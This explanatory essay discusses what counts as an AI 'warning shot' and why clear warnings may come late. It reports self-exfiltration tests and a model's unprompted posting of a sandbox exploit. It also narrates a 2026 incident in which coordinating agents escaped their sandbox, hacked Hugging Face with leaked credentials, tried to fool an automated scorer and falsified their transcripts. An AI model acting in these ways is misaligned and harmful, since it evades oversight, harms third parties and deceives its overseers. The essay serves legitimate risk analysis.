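# Warning shots for AI catastrophe, from attempted escape to mass-casualty harm

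## What a warning shot is

A warning shot is an event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a catastrophic danger from AI while there is still time to respond. *What is a "warning shot"?*, a page on the introductory AI risk website AISafety.info, gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system of roughly human intelligence tries to take over a data centre and people stop it before it does significant harm. AISafety.info credits the first use of the term in AI safety to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. By July 2026 the term had reached a general audience. After AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, HitRecord's video *There's Been a Real AI Warning Shot* explained the term as something an AI does that causes no great harm now but suggests that AI could do great harm later.

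The idea matters because many people are waiting for a warning shot. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay that favours halting the push towards superintelligence (AI more intelligent than all humans), attributes some of this waiting to the gap between the harms AI causes today and the far larger ones that worried researchers predict. Waiting is reasonable only if a recognisable warning arrives early enough to act on.

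### What the warning would be about

Most of the candidate events involve AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. They run programs, browse the web, send messages and choose what to do next. An agent can do damage because of misalignment, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, or because of misuse, meaning people deliberately use it to do harm. For example, if an agent breaks into a company's servers because a criminal told it to, that is misuse, but if it does so without being told to, because the servers hold the answers to a test it is taking, that is misalignment. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human oversight and nobody has an easy way to restore it. In the literature, loss of control usually results from misalignment, though a person could also release an uncontrolled agent on purpose.

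People use "catastrophe" for anything from a plane crash to the end of the species. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) follows Toby Ord in defining existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so would a world in which billions of people live on but have permanently lost power to AI systems. An AI-assisted attack that killed a hundred thousand people would be horrifying, but by this standard it could still be a warning shot, because it would reveal a danger greater than the harm it caused.

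An event is useful as a warning only if it shows people the danger before the point of no return, the moment after which a response can no longer prevent the catastrophe. That moment may come long before anyone gets hurt. As Carlsmith notes, an AI system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world might be very difficult to eradicate. If that system were capable enough, the copying itself could be the point of no return, and people might carry on with ordinary life for some time without knowing it had happened.

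### Four attempts at a definition

In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI. To count, it must change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who are sceptical or dismissive at the time. His example, which he thought unlikely, was an AI about as smart as a very smart politician that escapes and tries to conquer the world but takes over only North Korea.

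That is a very high bar. One commenter replied that COVID-19 would probably fail it as a warning about pandemics, and that perhaps no event would ever again pass it for any existential risk. The commenter expected plenty of smaller trouble instead, such as AI employees who embezzle, AI assistants that threaten their users, and AI soldiers that desert. Kokotajlo agreed that events which persuade a tenth of the sceptics deserve study too, and that he had been unfair to count only single events, since a run of minor ones could convince people just as well. He still thought an embezzling AI would fall short of the 50% mark, because sceptics would dismiss it as an isolated case. He is probably right, but the share of sceptics who change their minds measures how well a warning worked, and it seems a mistake to make that part of the definition.

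EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a reference entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by making people more worried about later catastrophes. The foiled data-centre takeover doesn't meet this definition because it does no harm on a global scale. Neither does Three Mile Island, the partial meltdown at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant in 1979. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of such events from the history of other technologies, rates the harm from that accident as too small to measure. Yet the accident reinforced safety rules that were already tightening, and no new American nuclear plant began construction for decades. AISafety.info calls it a notable warning shot, and recognises both a broad usage that covers any worrying AI-caused event and a narrow one that requires something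 like mass death.

The requirement that risk fall would also, oddly, exclude a disaster that governments ignored, however plainly it had shown the danger.

In section 6.2 of his report, Carlsmith describes warning shots as cases of misaligned power-seeking that people notice and correct in comparatively weak AI systems, including cases that researchers provoke on purpose in a contained setting. They don't have to involve mass harm or change anyone's mind. His examples are agents that lie to humans, break out of contained environments, gain unauthorised access to resources or tamper with the channels that deliver their rewards. He writes that such evidence "should make us sit up straight", but he is much less sure that people will react well. A developer who penalises a model for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that get detected, and more capable systems may give fewer such signs.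 Awareness also doesn't guarantee action. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but emissions remain an unsolved problem.

Carlsmith's definition is the most useful of the four because it ties the term to what an event shows, but it is too narrow because it covers only misaligned AI. It would exclude a biological attack by people who used AI, which most of the current discussion treats as a leading candidate for a warning shot. The definition at the head of this section keeps his emphasis on evidence and also covers misuse.

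### Fire alarms, near misses and other relatives

Writers often treat "warning shot" and "fire alarm" as synonyms, which hides a real disagreement. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from an experiment in which smoke seeps into a room where students are sitting. A student alone responds 75% of the time. Students in groups respond far less often, because each is afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving socially acceptable. Yudkowsky claims that artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability across all domains, has no such alarm. In an extract in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), he predicts that people who hold back will, at best, act too late to help much.

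A fire alarm gives people permission to act together, while a warning shot gives them information about a danger. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* offers a good test case, an AI that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Solving olympiad problems is not dangerous. The medal could work as an alarm only if people had widely agreed beforehand that human-level reasoning would soon follow, and they had not. When AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, people reacted much as they had to the earlier results in chess and Go. The data-centre takeover is the reverse case because it reveals a danger, but everyone who hears of it may still wait to see what others do.

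Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), calling people caught in this mutual hesitation "groupstruck". She doubted that a single alarm is what gets them to act, and thought groups have other ways to overcome the hesitation. If she is right, the lack of a fire alarm for AI is less of a handicap than it sounds, and several moderate events might be enough to prompt action.

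"Warning sign" is the loosest of these terms. The EA Forum uses it for any event that raises concern about an existential risk, and gives an exceptionally persuasive book as an example. Such a book could change more minds than a laboratory incident, but it isn't a warning shot because it would change them by argument, without an AI having done anything.

A near miss is a chain of events that almost ends in disaster. The Cold War had several, including occasions when commanders almost ordered nuclear attacks. A near miss that stays secret is a warning only to the people who know about it. A warning shot can also happen without a near miss. For example, a model that cheats on a test by breaking into someone else's computers may reveal an alarming tendency without coming close to causing a catastrophe.

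Political scientists use the term "focusing event," which Thomas Birkland developed in the 1990s to explain how disasters change policy agendas. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, is concentrated in one place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same moment. One example is the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which released 10 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 then phased in double hulls. The spill showed people the danger of oil spills, but AI Impacts judges that the growth of public concern about climate change soon afterwards was mostly unrelated. A warning shot has to indicate something worse than what has just happened. It also may not be a focusing event at first, because a few engineers can learn of it months before the public does.

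### Strong and weak warning shots

In an online exchange later in 2020, AI safety researchers began to separate strong warning shots from weak ones. A strong warning shot is an unmistakable act, such as an AI's failed attempt to take over the world, while a weak one is a lesser failure that people can interpret as a fixable fault. A familiar example by then was an AI trained on a boat-racing game that had learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finish the race. Many specialists found it obvious that an AI would do this kind of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

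Other examples from the exchange were hypothetical: an AI assistant pretends not to know how to use a scheduling tool because it would rather use email, an AI in charge of a company embezzles money, and an AI blows up a building after hiding the plan from its users because it knows they would stop it. The last would be huge news, so "strong" and "weak" are better understood as ends of a scale than as two separate categories.

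The researchers disagreed about how much weak warning shots would achieve. One expected them to increase caution only moderately, leaving the overall picture much the same. Another thought they could increase it greatly, because politicians act when experts agree and can explain the danger simply, and experts can come to agree based on failures they catch during training, before anyone is harmed. A third did not count laboratory findings as warning shots. He thought a warning shot required a deployed model to cause obvious harm in the real world, and he compared the difference to that between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having had Chernobyl.

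The comparison is fair when it comes to public attention, but it no longer works well as a boundary. The break-out of July 2026 falls on both sides of it, because a model that was still being tested hacked a real company.

### Is the idea circular?

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern Branwen argues that the concept is confused. A warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so people who promise to worry once they see one are only promising to worry once something convinces them. Gwern adds that in a warning shot, by definition, nothing bad happened that time. If soldiers at a checkpoint fire on a car that failed to stop and kill the people inside, nobody calls that a warning shot. And if nothing bad happened, an observer can always call the event a minor bug. The EA Forum's definition requires a global catastrophe, so it excludes every case that Gwern's allows.

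Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened to kill users or report them to the police. Everyone knew it could do neither, and people laughed at the threats, set them to music and made memes of them, while Microsoft treated the behaviour as something to patch. Gwern likens this to adults laughing when a small child coldly threatens to kill them. Adults can laugh because children almost always grow up to be moral, but nobody has that assurance about AI. Similarly, before major industrial accidents, faults often occur without consequence and people conclude that the danger was overblown. After the explosion, investigators find a long series of ignored warnings.

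One can answer that an event's value as evidence is separate from its effect on people. Its value as evidence depends on how much more probable the event is if the danger is real than if it is not, and Bayes' rule shows how far that should move someone:

odds of danger after the event = odds before × (probability of the event if the danger is real ÷ probability of the event if it is not)

Suppose a certain kind of escape is ten times as likely if present training methods produce dangerously misaligned AI as it is if they don't. After seeing such an escape, someone who had put the chance that they do at 1% should raise it to about 9%, and someone who began at 30% should move to about 81%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but only the second now thinks the danger is more likely than not. Gwern is right that "I am convinced" is a conclusion, but the factor of ten doesn't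 depend on whether anyone is convinced or was even paying attention.

History supports separating evidence from effect, since events that provide very little evidence can have a large effect. AI Impacts rates both mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep as of low relevance to genetically modified crops. Opposition to those crops nevertheless rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and a de facto EU moratorium followed. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* describes the opposite case, using a hypothetical set of deaths that the public first blames on failing health technology. By the time investigators find the true cause, many people have moved on, others do not believe it, and those who do believe it cannot agree on what it implies. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* also accepts the separation. It focuses on what would move people to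 act, so it treats the perception that AI was the cause as important and does not consider it critical that AI actually was.

This answers the charge of circularity, but people also disagree about the factor. Someone who thinks Sydney was only imitating threatening text will say that the threats were about equally probable whether or not AI is dangerous. The factor is then about one, and the event should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. That position is coherent. Agreeing on how to interpret an event before it happens would help. Some researchers have suggested describing a specific demonstration to officials and asking them to agree in advance that, if it succeeded, something would have to be done. The description would then come before the verdict, which is what Gwern says is always missing. Officials might not keep to the agreement, and Gwern's remarks on how people shift the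 bar for nuclear risk give some reason to doubt that they would.

### The range of candidate events

Of the candidate warning shots, attempted escape does the least direct harm. A model tries to break out of its sandbox, the isolated computing environment where developers train or test it, or tries to copy its own weights (the numbers that make it up) out of its developer's systems, which researchers call self-exfiltration. This can reveal misalignment even if nobody dies, provided the model has plainly worked to defeat the security around it.

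In a cyberattack, an AI agent does much of the work of breaking into computers, possibly those that run a power grid or a water supply. The danger shown is usually misuse. Attribution, which means proving to the satisfaction of those who must act that AI caused or materially enabled the event, starts to be a problem here. Military errors are even harder to attribute, because when an AI-assisted strike hits the wrong target, the fault may lie with the software, old intelligence or the officer who approved it, and much of the record is secret.

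A biological attack could kill the most people, but the outbreak itself would not show whether AI had given the attacker uplift, meaning extra ability compared with other tools. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* points out that the origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved, after between 15 and 35 million excess deaths.

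## What makes a case clear, and the argument that clear cases are rare and costly

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 is about cause. AI incidents raise a second question, because people who agree that AI caused an event can easily disagree about which danger it shows. It may show misalignment, misuse, or operator error, where people set a system up badly or relied on it carelessly. A clear case has to settle both questions.

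### Cause and meaning

The cause of the July 2026 break-out is clear, but its significance is less clear. OpenAI agents hacked their way online and attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation, according to The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, headlined its August newsletter "The most urgent warning shot yet". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental doom-saying, accepts that the agents violated instructions, hacked outside databases and covered up their cheating, but finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. The disagreement is partly about words, since an agent can pursue an aim nobody intended without having anything like a will.

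Now suppose a terrorist group releases an engineered virus and posts a video claiming responsibility. The attack is plainly deliberate, so if a chatbot helped, people would know the danger was misuse. But investigators may never learn whether the group used a chatbot or only textbooks and a trained biologist.

Operator error can also produce a frightening event with a known cause. *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe*, from Big Technology, cites a report that armed US troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's inaccurate output. The military called off the operation at the last second, with planes already in the air. The chatbot's error is less worrying than how far people got before anyone checked its answer.

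What people demand after a disaster depends on which danger they think it revealed. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to their 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a terrorist who jailbreaks an AI, tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, and uses it to make a bioweapon. AI companies could say that the real danger was bad people, so they must hurry to build AI for pandemic defence. They could also say that the trick worked only because the model was too stupid to notice it, so the answer is a more intelligent model. Both responses accept that AI helped cause the disaster, but both would speed up the development that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

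The same page explains why it is hard to agree on what an AI incident means. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a worn silver-plated wire near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and could then fix the design. When an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. People can therefore have proof from logs that a model did something and still disagree about why.

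A large number of deaths doesn't necessarily make a case clearer. *What Convincing Warning Shot Could Help Prevent Extinction* cites a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of doom at 0.1%. They would raise it to 1% if an evaluation group found an AI that could replicate autonomously and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% after escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. By Bayes' rule, they were treating the evaluation result as about ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, and the disaster as only about two and a half times as likely. The evaluation result would persuade them more even though it harmed no one, presumably because it bears directly on loss of control. But the sceptics were predicting their own future opinions, and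 people may react quite differently to real deaths.

### Eight criteria for a warning that works

The 2026 essay *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists eight criteria that an event would need to meet to produce an effective response to superintelligence. Agreement that AI caused the event is only one of them.

To be useful as a warning, the event has to be likely and has to happen while prevention is still possible. *What Convincing Warning Shot Could Help Prevent Extinction* quotes an AI researcher who would change their mind if an AI took control of a data centre, but argues that this would probably be too late.

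A visceral event makes an impression on people, as footage of an armed robot confronting a human would. A sudden event does its harm quickly enough that people experience it as a moment. When harm builds gradually, people get used to each step, a process the essay calls "frog boiling". For example, drones delivered tear gas in 2018 and again in 2024, and each use caused regional outrage but no lasting response.

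The event should also be unexpected. If people had already predicted it, they have no reason to change their beliefs, and if it is only slightly outside what they thought plausible, they can dismiss it as bad luck. This is in tension with the requirement that the event be likely. The more often experts predict a certain kind of attack, the less it will surprise people, unless it is much worse than predicted.

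In the essay, an event meets the attribution criterion if people find it difficult to deny that AI progress was involved. They don't have to agree on whether the event shows misalignment or misuse, so an event could meet this criterion without being a clear case.

The event must then provoke backlash, meaning hostility to further AI development. Fear alone isn't enough, because frightened people may want more AI for protection, or may focus on recovering from the next disaster instead of preventing it. The eighth criterion is that a response is available, meaning that someone well placed is already advocating a developed and legitimate policy, preferably after easier policies have failed. The essay leaves this criterion out when it grades particular events, since it depends mostly on what people have prepared rather than on the event.

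### Passing most of the tests and still failing

An event can meet most of these criteria and still change nothing, because failing one may be enough to make it ineffective. Even an event that is likely to meet each criterion may be unlikely to meet them all. Suppose an event has happened and has an 80% chance of meeting each of the other seven criteria. If the chances are independent, it has only about a 21% chance of meeting all seven. In practice the chances are correlated, since a visceral event is often sudden too, so the true figure could be a good deal higher.

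Armed robots are a good example. They are likely and timely, because Ukraine has already used them in assaults, and in April 2026 it captured a position using only unmanned platforms. They are also very visceral. But they have arrived gradually, and if police in a wealthy democracy used them on a crowd, people might blame the police department or the manufacturer rather than the companies that develop advanced AI. A backlash is also doubtful, because Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing Ukrainian casualties by up to 30%, and a public that sees machines destroyed in place of soldiers may well want its own army to buy some.

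Other candidate warning shots have different weaknesses. The essay rates a pandemic highly for shock but poorly on attribution and backlash. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure would be easier to attribute, but it might surprise few people and lead mainly to demands for AI defences.

AI companies might keep racing even if a warning shot made everyone much more worried. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers competing to build artificial general intelligence when the winner takes nearly everything. Each developer compares its payoff from leading, L, with its payoff from following, F. A disaster lowers both payoffs by the same amount, D, so D cancels out of the equation L = F, which marks the point where a developer is indifferent between leading and following. A warning shot that makes everyone raise their estimate of D therefore does little to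 reduce the pressure to deploy first.

It could even make the race faster, because a developer that believes its own system would be safer than its rival's has more reason to win when a disaster would be worse. In this model, a warning shot works only if it is severe enough to lead to rules that change the payoffs, such as liability for harm or windfall clauses, which require the winner to share its gains. The result applies to developers deciding for themselves, and a government that could stop all of them would face a different choice.

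### Elmore's intensive-care patients

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, puts more weight on what people believe before the event. In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, she argues that a warning shot works when it does three things:

- It provides information that a person already knows would confirm that AI is dangerous and requires urgent action.
- It provides that information in a form the person can recognise quickly.
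- It indicates an appropriate next action.

Her example of success is her own reaction to ChatGPT. She knew the debates in linguistics about whether a machine could use language as people do, and that nobody had programmed rules of grammar into this one. When she saw it hold a conversation, she concluded at once that AI more capable than humans would arrive in her lifetime. Within months, she left her job in another field and started PauseAI US. ChatGPT hadn't harmed anyone, and millions of other people saw the same conversations and didn't draw that conclusion.

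This is compatible with the requirement that a warning be unexpected, because people can understand what an event would mean without expecting it to happen. Elmore already understood what it would mean if a computer could talk like that, but was surprised that one could.

As an example of a failure, she imagines an AI that runs the machines keeping intensive-care patients alive. It decides that the patients' deaths would minimize costs and suffering, and it kills several thousand of them. This is misalignment, and it kills about as many people as the September 11 attacks. But the public hears about a few deaths at one hospital and then a few at another, rather than several thousand deaths caused by an AI.

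The national news might first report a power outage as the cause. A second hospital blames a bad firmware update, based on an IT worker's best guess. The AI may have killed patients in different ways at different hospitals, so investigators find different leads at each one, while lawyers look for whichever explanation protects their clients. Journalists start to write about the poor state of the country's medical technology. Then one family suggests that somebody murdered their relative, who had an important position, and some people decide that the other patients were collateral damage. Intelligent people could reach all these conclusions, because each hospital has a plausible local explanation for its own deaths and the pattern appears only when someone compares the hospitals.

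By the time someone works out what happened, many people have settled on an explanation, and the AI industry may suppress the true one. Some of the people who accept the true explanation might ask whether doctors should have kept the patients alive at all, and the country ends up debating end-of-life care. When something similar happens again, people worry less because they have heard it before.

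The story depends on nobody comparing the hospitals early. If they all used the same company's system, an investigator might notice this within days. But *Warning Shots Risk in the Age of Epistemological Collapse* suggests that even a prompt finding might not be enough, because political groups now get their news through separate algorithms and live in what amount to different realities. An official report could convince one group and look like a cover-up to another.

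### The argument in four premises

Many of these worries fit together into an argument that waiting for a clear case is a bad plan:

1. Governments change policy on catastrophic AI risk only when sceptics accept that AI caused a grave event.
2. Sceptics can dismiss an event without deaths as a fault that developers will fix.
3. An AI able to make an unmistakable attempt to take power would wait until it could succeed.
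4. What remains is mass-casualty harm, from weaker AI systems or from people using them, and such harm is infrequent and hard to trace to AI.

The conclusion is that the clearest cases are unlikely and would kill many people. Premise 2 eliminates harmless events as candidates, premise 3 eliminates the failed takeover, and premise 4 describes what is left. If premise 1 is false, governments could act without a clear case. If premise 2 or premise 3 is false, a clear case could arrive with few deaths or none.

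"Grave" needs a threshold. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper defines a major AI-enabled terrorism incident as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He and his co-authors took these figures from certain laws on advanced AI. An attack that killed nobody could meet the financial threshold, so premise 2 must mean that sceptics would dismiss even some very expensive events.

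Some people inside the AI companies believe premise 1. According to Axios reporting quoted in PJ Media's *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident' Is 'Inevitable'* (2026), company executives think regulation has no chance of passing now and want to shape the laws that American leaders will turn to after a first catastrophe. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* makes the weaker claim that measures such as pauses and mandatory oversight may be open to discussion only after a concrete incident. Governments find it hard to justify acting on a forecast, and easier to justify responding to a failure that has already happened.

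*Warning Shots: A Theory*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, rejects premise 1, which it says many people take for granted. It argues that politicians could wait for most kinds of disaster because their own lives weren't at stake, but a single AI incident could kill them along with everyone else. The post compares this to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments seem to have understood before anyone detonated one. It also expects job losses and less harmful incidents, including the Hugging Face hack, to build support for action. One commenter replied that most people's beliefs about AI are emotional and change only when something visceral happens, though a vivid fictional scenario might be enough.

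Gwern Branwen states premise 2 when he remarks that one person's warning shot is another's easily patched bug. Yudkowsky and Soares agree. On If Anyone Builds It, they describe the response to AIs that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests as a collective shrug. The attempts were rare or happened in contrived settings, and a slightly better attempt later will no longer be news. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* gives a milder version of the sceptical response. It classes a model that goes rogue and causes mischief as a "crisis risk", which could kill people but would not end civilisation, and argues that such risks justify regulation.

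Yudkowsky and Soares are also the main proponents of premise 3. They argue that an AI that could kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that gave people time to shut it down. They apply this to superintelligence and don't claim that weaker systems will be safe. If they are right, any disaster that people survive would almost certainly come from a much less capable AI, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it.

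*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* provides the main support for premise 4 by arguing that it would be difficult to prove that AI helped cause a pandemic. Casper expects major terrorism incidents to involve poorly safeguarded models or open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no record with its developer, which would make the AI's role even harder to trace. *What Convincing Warning Shot Could Help Prevent Extinction* adds that an AI able to cause harm on the scale of 100,000 deaths might need to replicate and adapt on its own in the outside world, in which case the warning could come after the point of no return.

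The executives who accept premise 1 are much less likely to accept that grave events are infrequent. According to PJ Media, citing Axios, they expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, and many industry insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, think a clear warning may never come, but they don't accept premise 1. They allow that a new algorithm, some unrelated social effect of AI or even their own book could turn the public against superintelligence before any disaster.

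## Attempted escape in laboratory tests and in the break-outs of 2026

AI systems' escape attempts have killed nobody so far, so they are a good real-world test of premise 2. If sceptics can dismiss any harmless event as a fault that developers will fix, they should have found these easy to dismiss.

"Escape" covers very different acts, from writing about getting out to actually leaving a sandbox. Even a model that has left its sandbox is usually still running on its developer's computers, where staff can switch it off.

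| Step | Seen by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about escape | Yes, in the notes that models write before they act |
| Trying to escape in a staged test | Yes, since at least 2024 |
| Leaving a real sandbox | Yes, both on instruction and unprompted |
| Copying its own weights | Only in tests where researchers had put the files within reach |
| Surviving independently | No |

The last two steps matter most for loss of control, because a model that has copied itself elsewhere may be very hard to eradicate. But the copy would keep running only if somebody paid for its computing power and it could stop the hardware's owners from removing it.

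### Staged tests

Some of the best-known early tests date from December 2024. Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave several models a goal and told them firmly to pursue it. It also left a memo for them to find, saying that a new model with different aims would soon replace them. The models had access to dummy files that looked like their own weights. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for its o1 model, o1 tried to copy those files over its replacement in 2% of cases. The firm instruction probably explains much of this behaviour.

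That month, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether models could copy themselves when told to. They let two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, run commands on a computer that held their weights. Meta's model produced a separate working copy of itself in 50% of trials and Alibaba's did so in 90%. But copying files on a machine with no security around them is routine system administration, so the result is evidence of skill and only weak evidence of what a model would do without being told to.

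In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a case in which a model had to get past real security. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* records that Anthropic told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to get round the network restrictions of a secured sandbox and contact a researcher. The model succeeded, and Futurism, quoting Anthropic's documentation, reports that the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. In another case, it found a way to edit files without permission and took further steps to keep its edits out of the change history.

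Anthropic had ordered the break-out, so it is evidence only of what the model could do. The public posts are more worrying because the model made them without being asked and they could have helped an attacker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* places them among several reckless or deceptive acts by early versions of the model, all in pursuit of goals that users had set.

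### When the developer catches one

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that a developer might keep using a model after catching it trying to escape, despite having better evidence than anyone else. He imagined a company whose AI systems do most of its research, with a vast number of copies running in parallel, and whose monitors catch one copy trying to hack the company's data centre. Staff who already feared misalignment would want to stop using the model. Their colleagues could reply that models do odd things all the time, and that this one may have been imitating the science fiction in its training data. The company would have one strange record among millions, and could lose its lead over competitors if it stopped.

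The argument that an escape attempt was a fluke is most convincing when nobody can reproduce the attempt. If the company reruns the situation and sees the same behaviour in a large share of runs, staff can no longer make that argument. They can still propose to train the behaviour away, though Carlsmith's worry about penalising lies applies here too.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

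OpenAI had several chances to catch its agents before they attacked anyone else. Its technical report on the incident starts on 8 May 2026, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required files it could not reach without internet access. The agent tried to get online through an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. It failed, but left a file on the server. On 12 May another agent, missing a different file, left a note there asking other agents to upload the file it needed. More agents found the notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately were now using the server as a message board.

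By 26 May agents had used information from the board to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then, but training continued.

On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the package server. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI's security staff discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used. The tests resumed on 7 July.

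This fits Shlegeris's argument only loosely, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have reviewed all the evidence and decided that it was harmless. Different people saw different parts of it. The leaders who handled the July alert repaired a server, and OpenAI writes that they did not know how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

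On 8 July the agents built a new message board and found another way to get online. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to start running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked computers). They also downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

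Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Outside investigators suspect that an external process shut them down but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

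OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, after agents had attacked its own infrastructure and gained administrator access to a research cluster. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

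### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records at its offices for six days, and could redact non-public information. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of those involved were copies of the internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was testing with some of its safeguards off.

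The investigators found that most of the agents were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than steal the answers, as early accounts had said. Because of mistakes in ExploitGym, many of its tasks cannot be solved by the permitted route, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They therefore sought records stored at Hugging Face that might explain how the scorer worked.

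The agents were wrong about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. It also reports that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag, which is hard to explain if they mainly wanted answers. The impossible tasks clearly mattered either way, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

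An agent that studies its examiner in order to deceive it is more worrying than one that steals a single answer, because it is learning to defeat oversight in ways that could work on many other tasks.

Some of the agents also falsified their own records. They developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another, and Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. Every case they found was a small and obvious trial of the technique. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators can't rule out having missed subtler cases. In the reasoning they saw, the agents always meant to fool the automated scorer and never mentioned fooling people. The agents made no effort to hide their reasoning, which is how the investigators know what they were planning.

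Many agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that attacking an outside company with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized", and added that it still had a goal to reach. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack joined in. They reasoned that the research would be useful to everyone on the board, and they seem to have been generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, which may partly explain this, but the investigators did not look into it.

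The agents were willing to end their own runs so that others could cheat, whereas in most stories about AI escape the system is trying to survive. Learning how the tests worked required experiments that would probably make the volunteers fail their own tasks, so the board's coordinators recruited agents that had little computing budget left. One message told a volunteer to go ahead if it would accept "permadeath", and it did.

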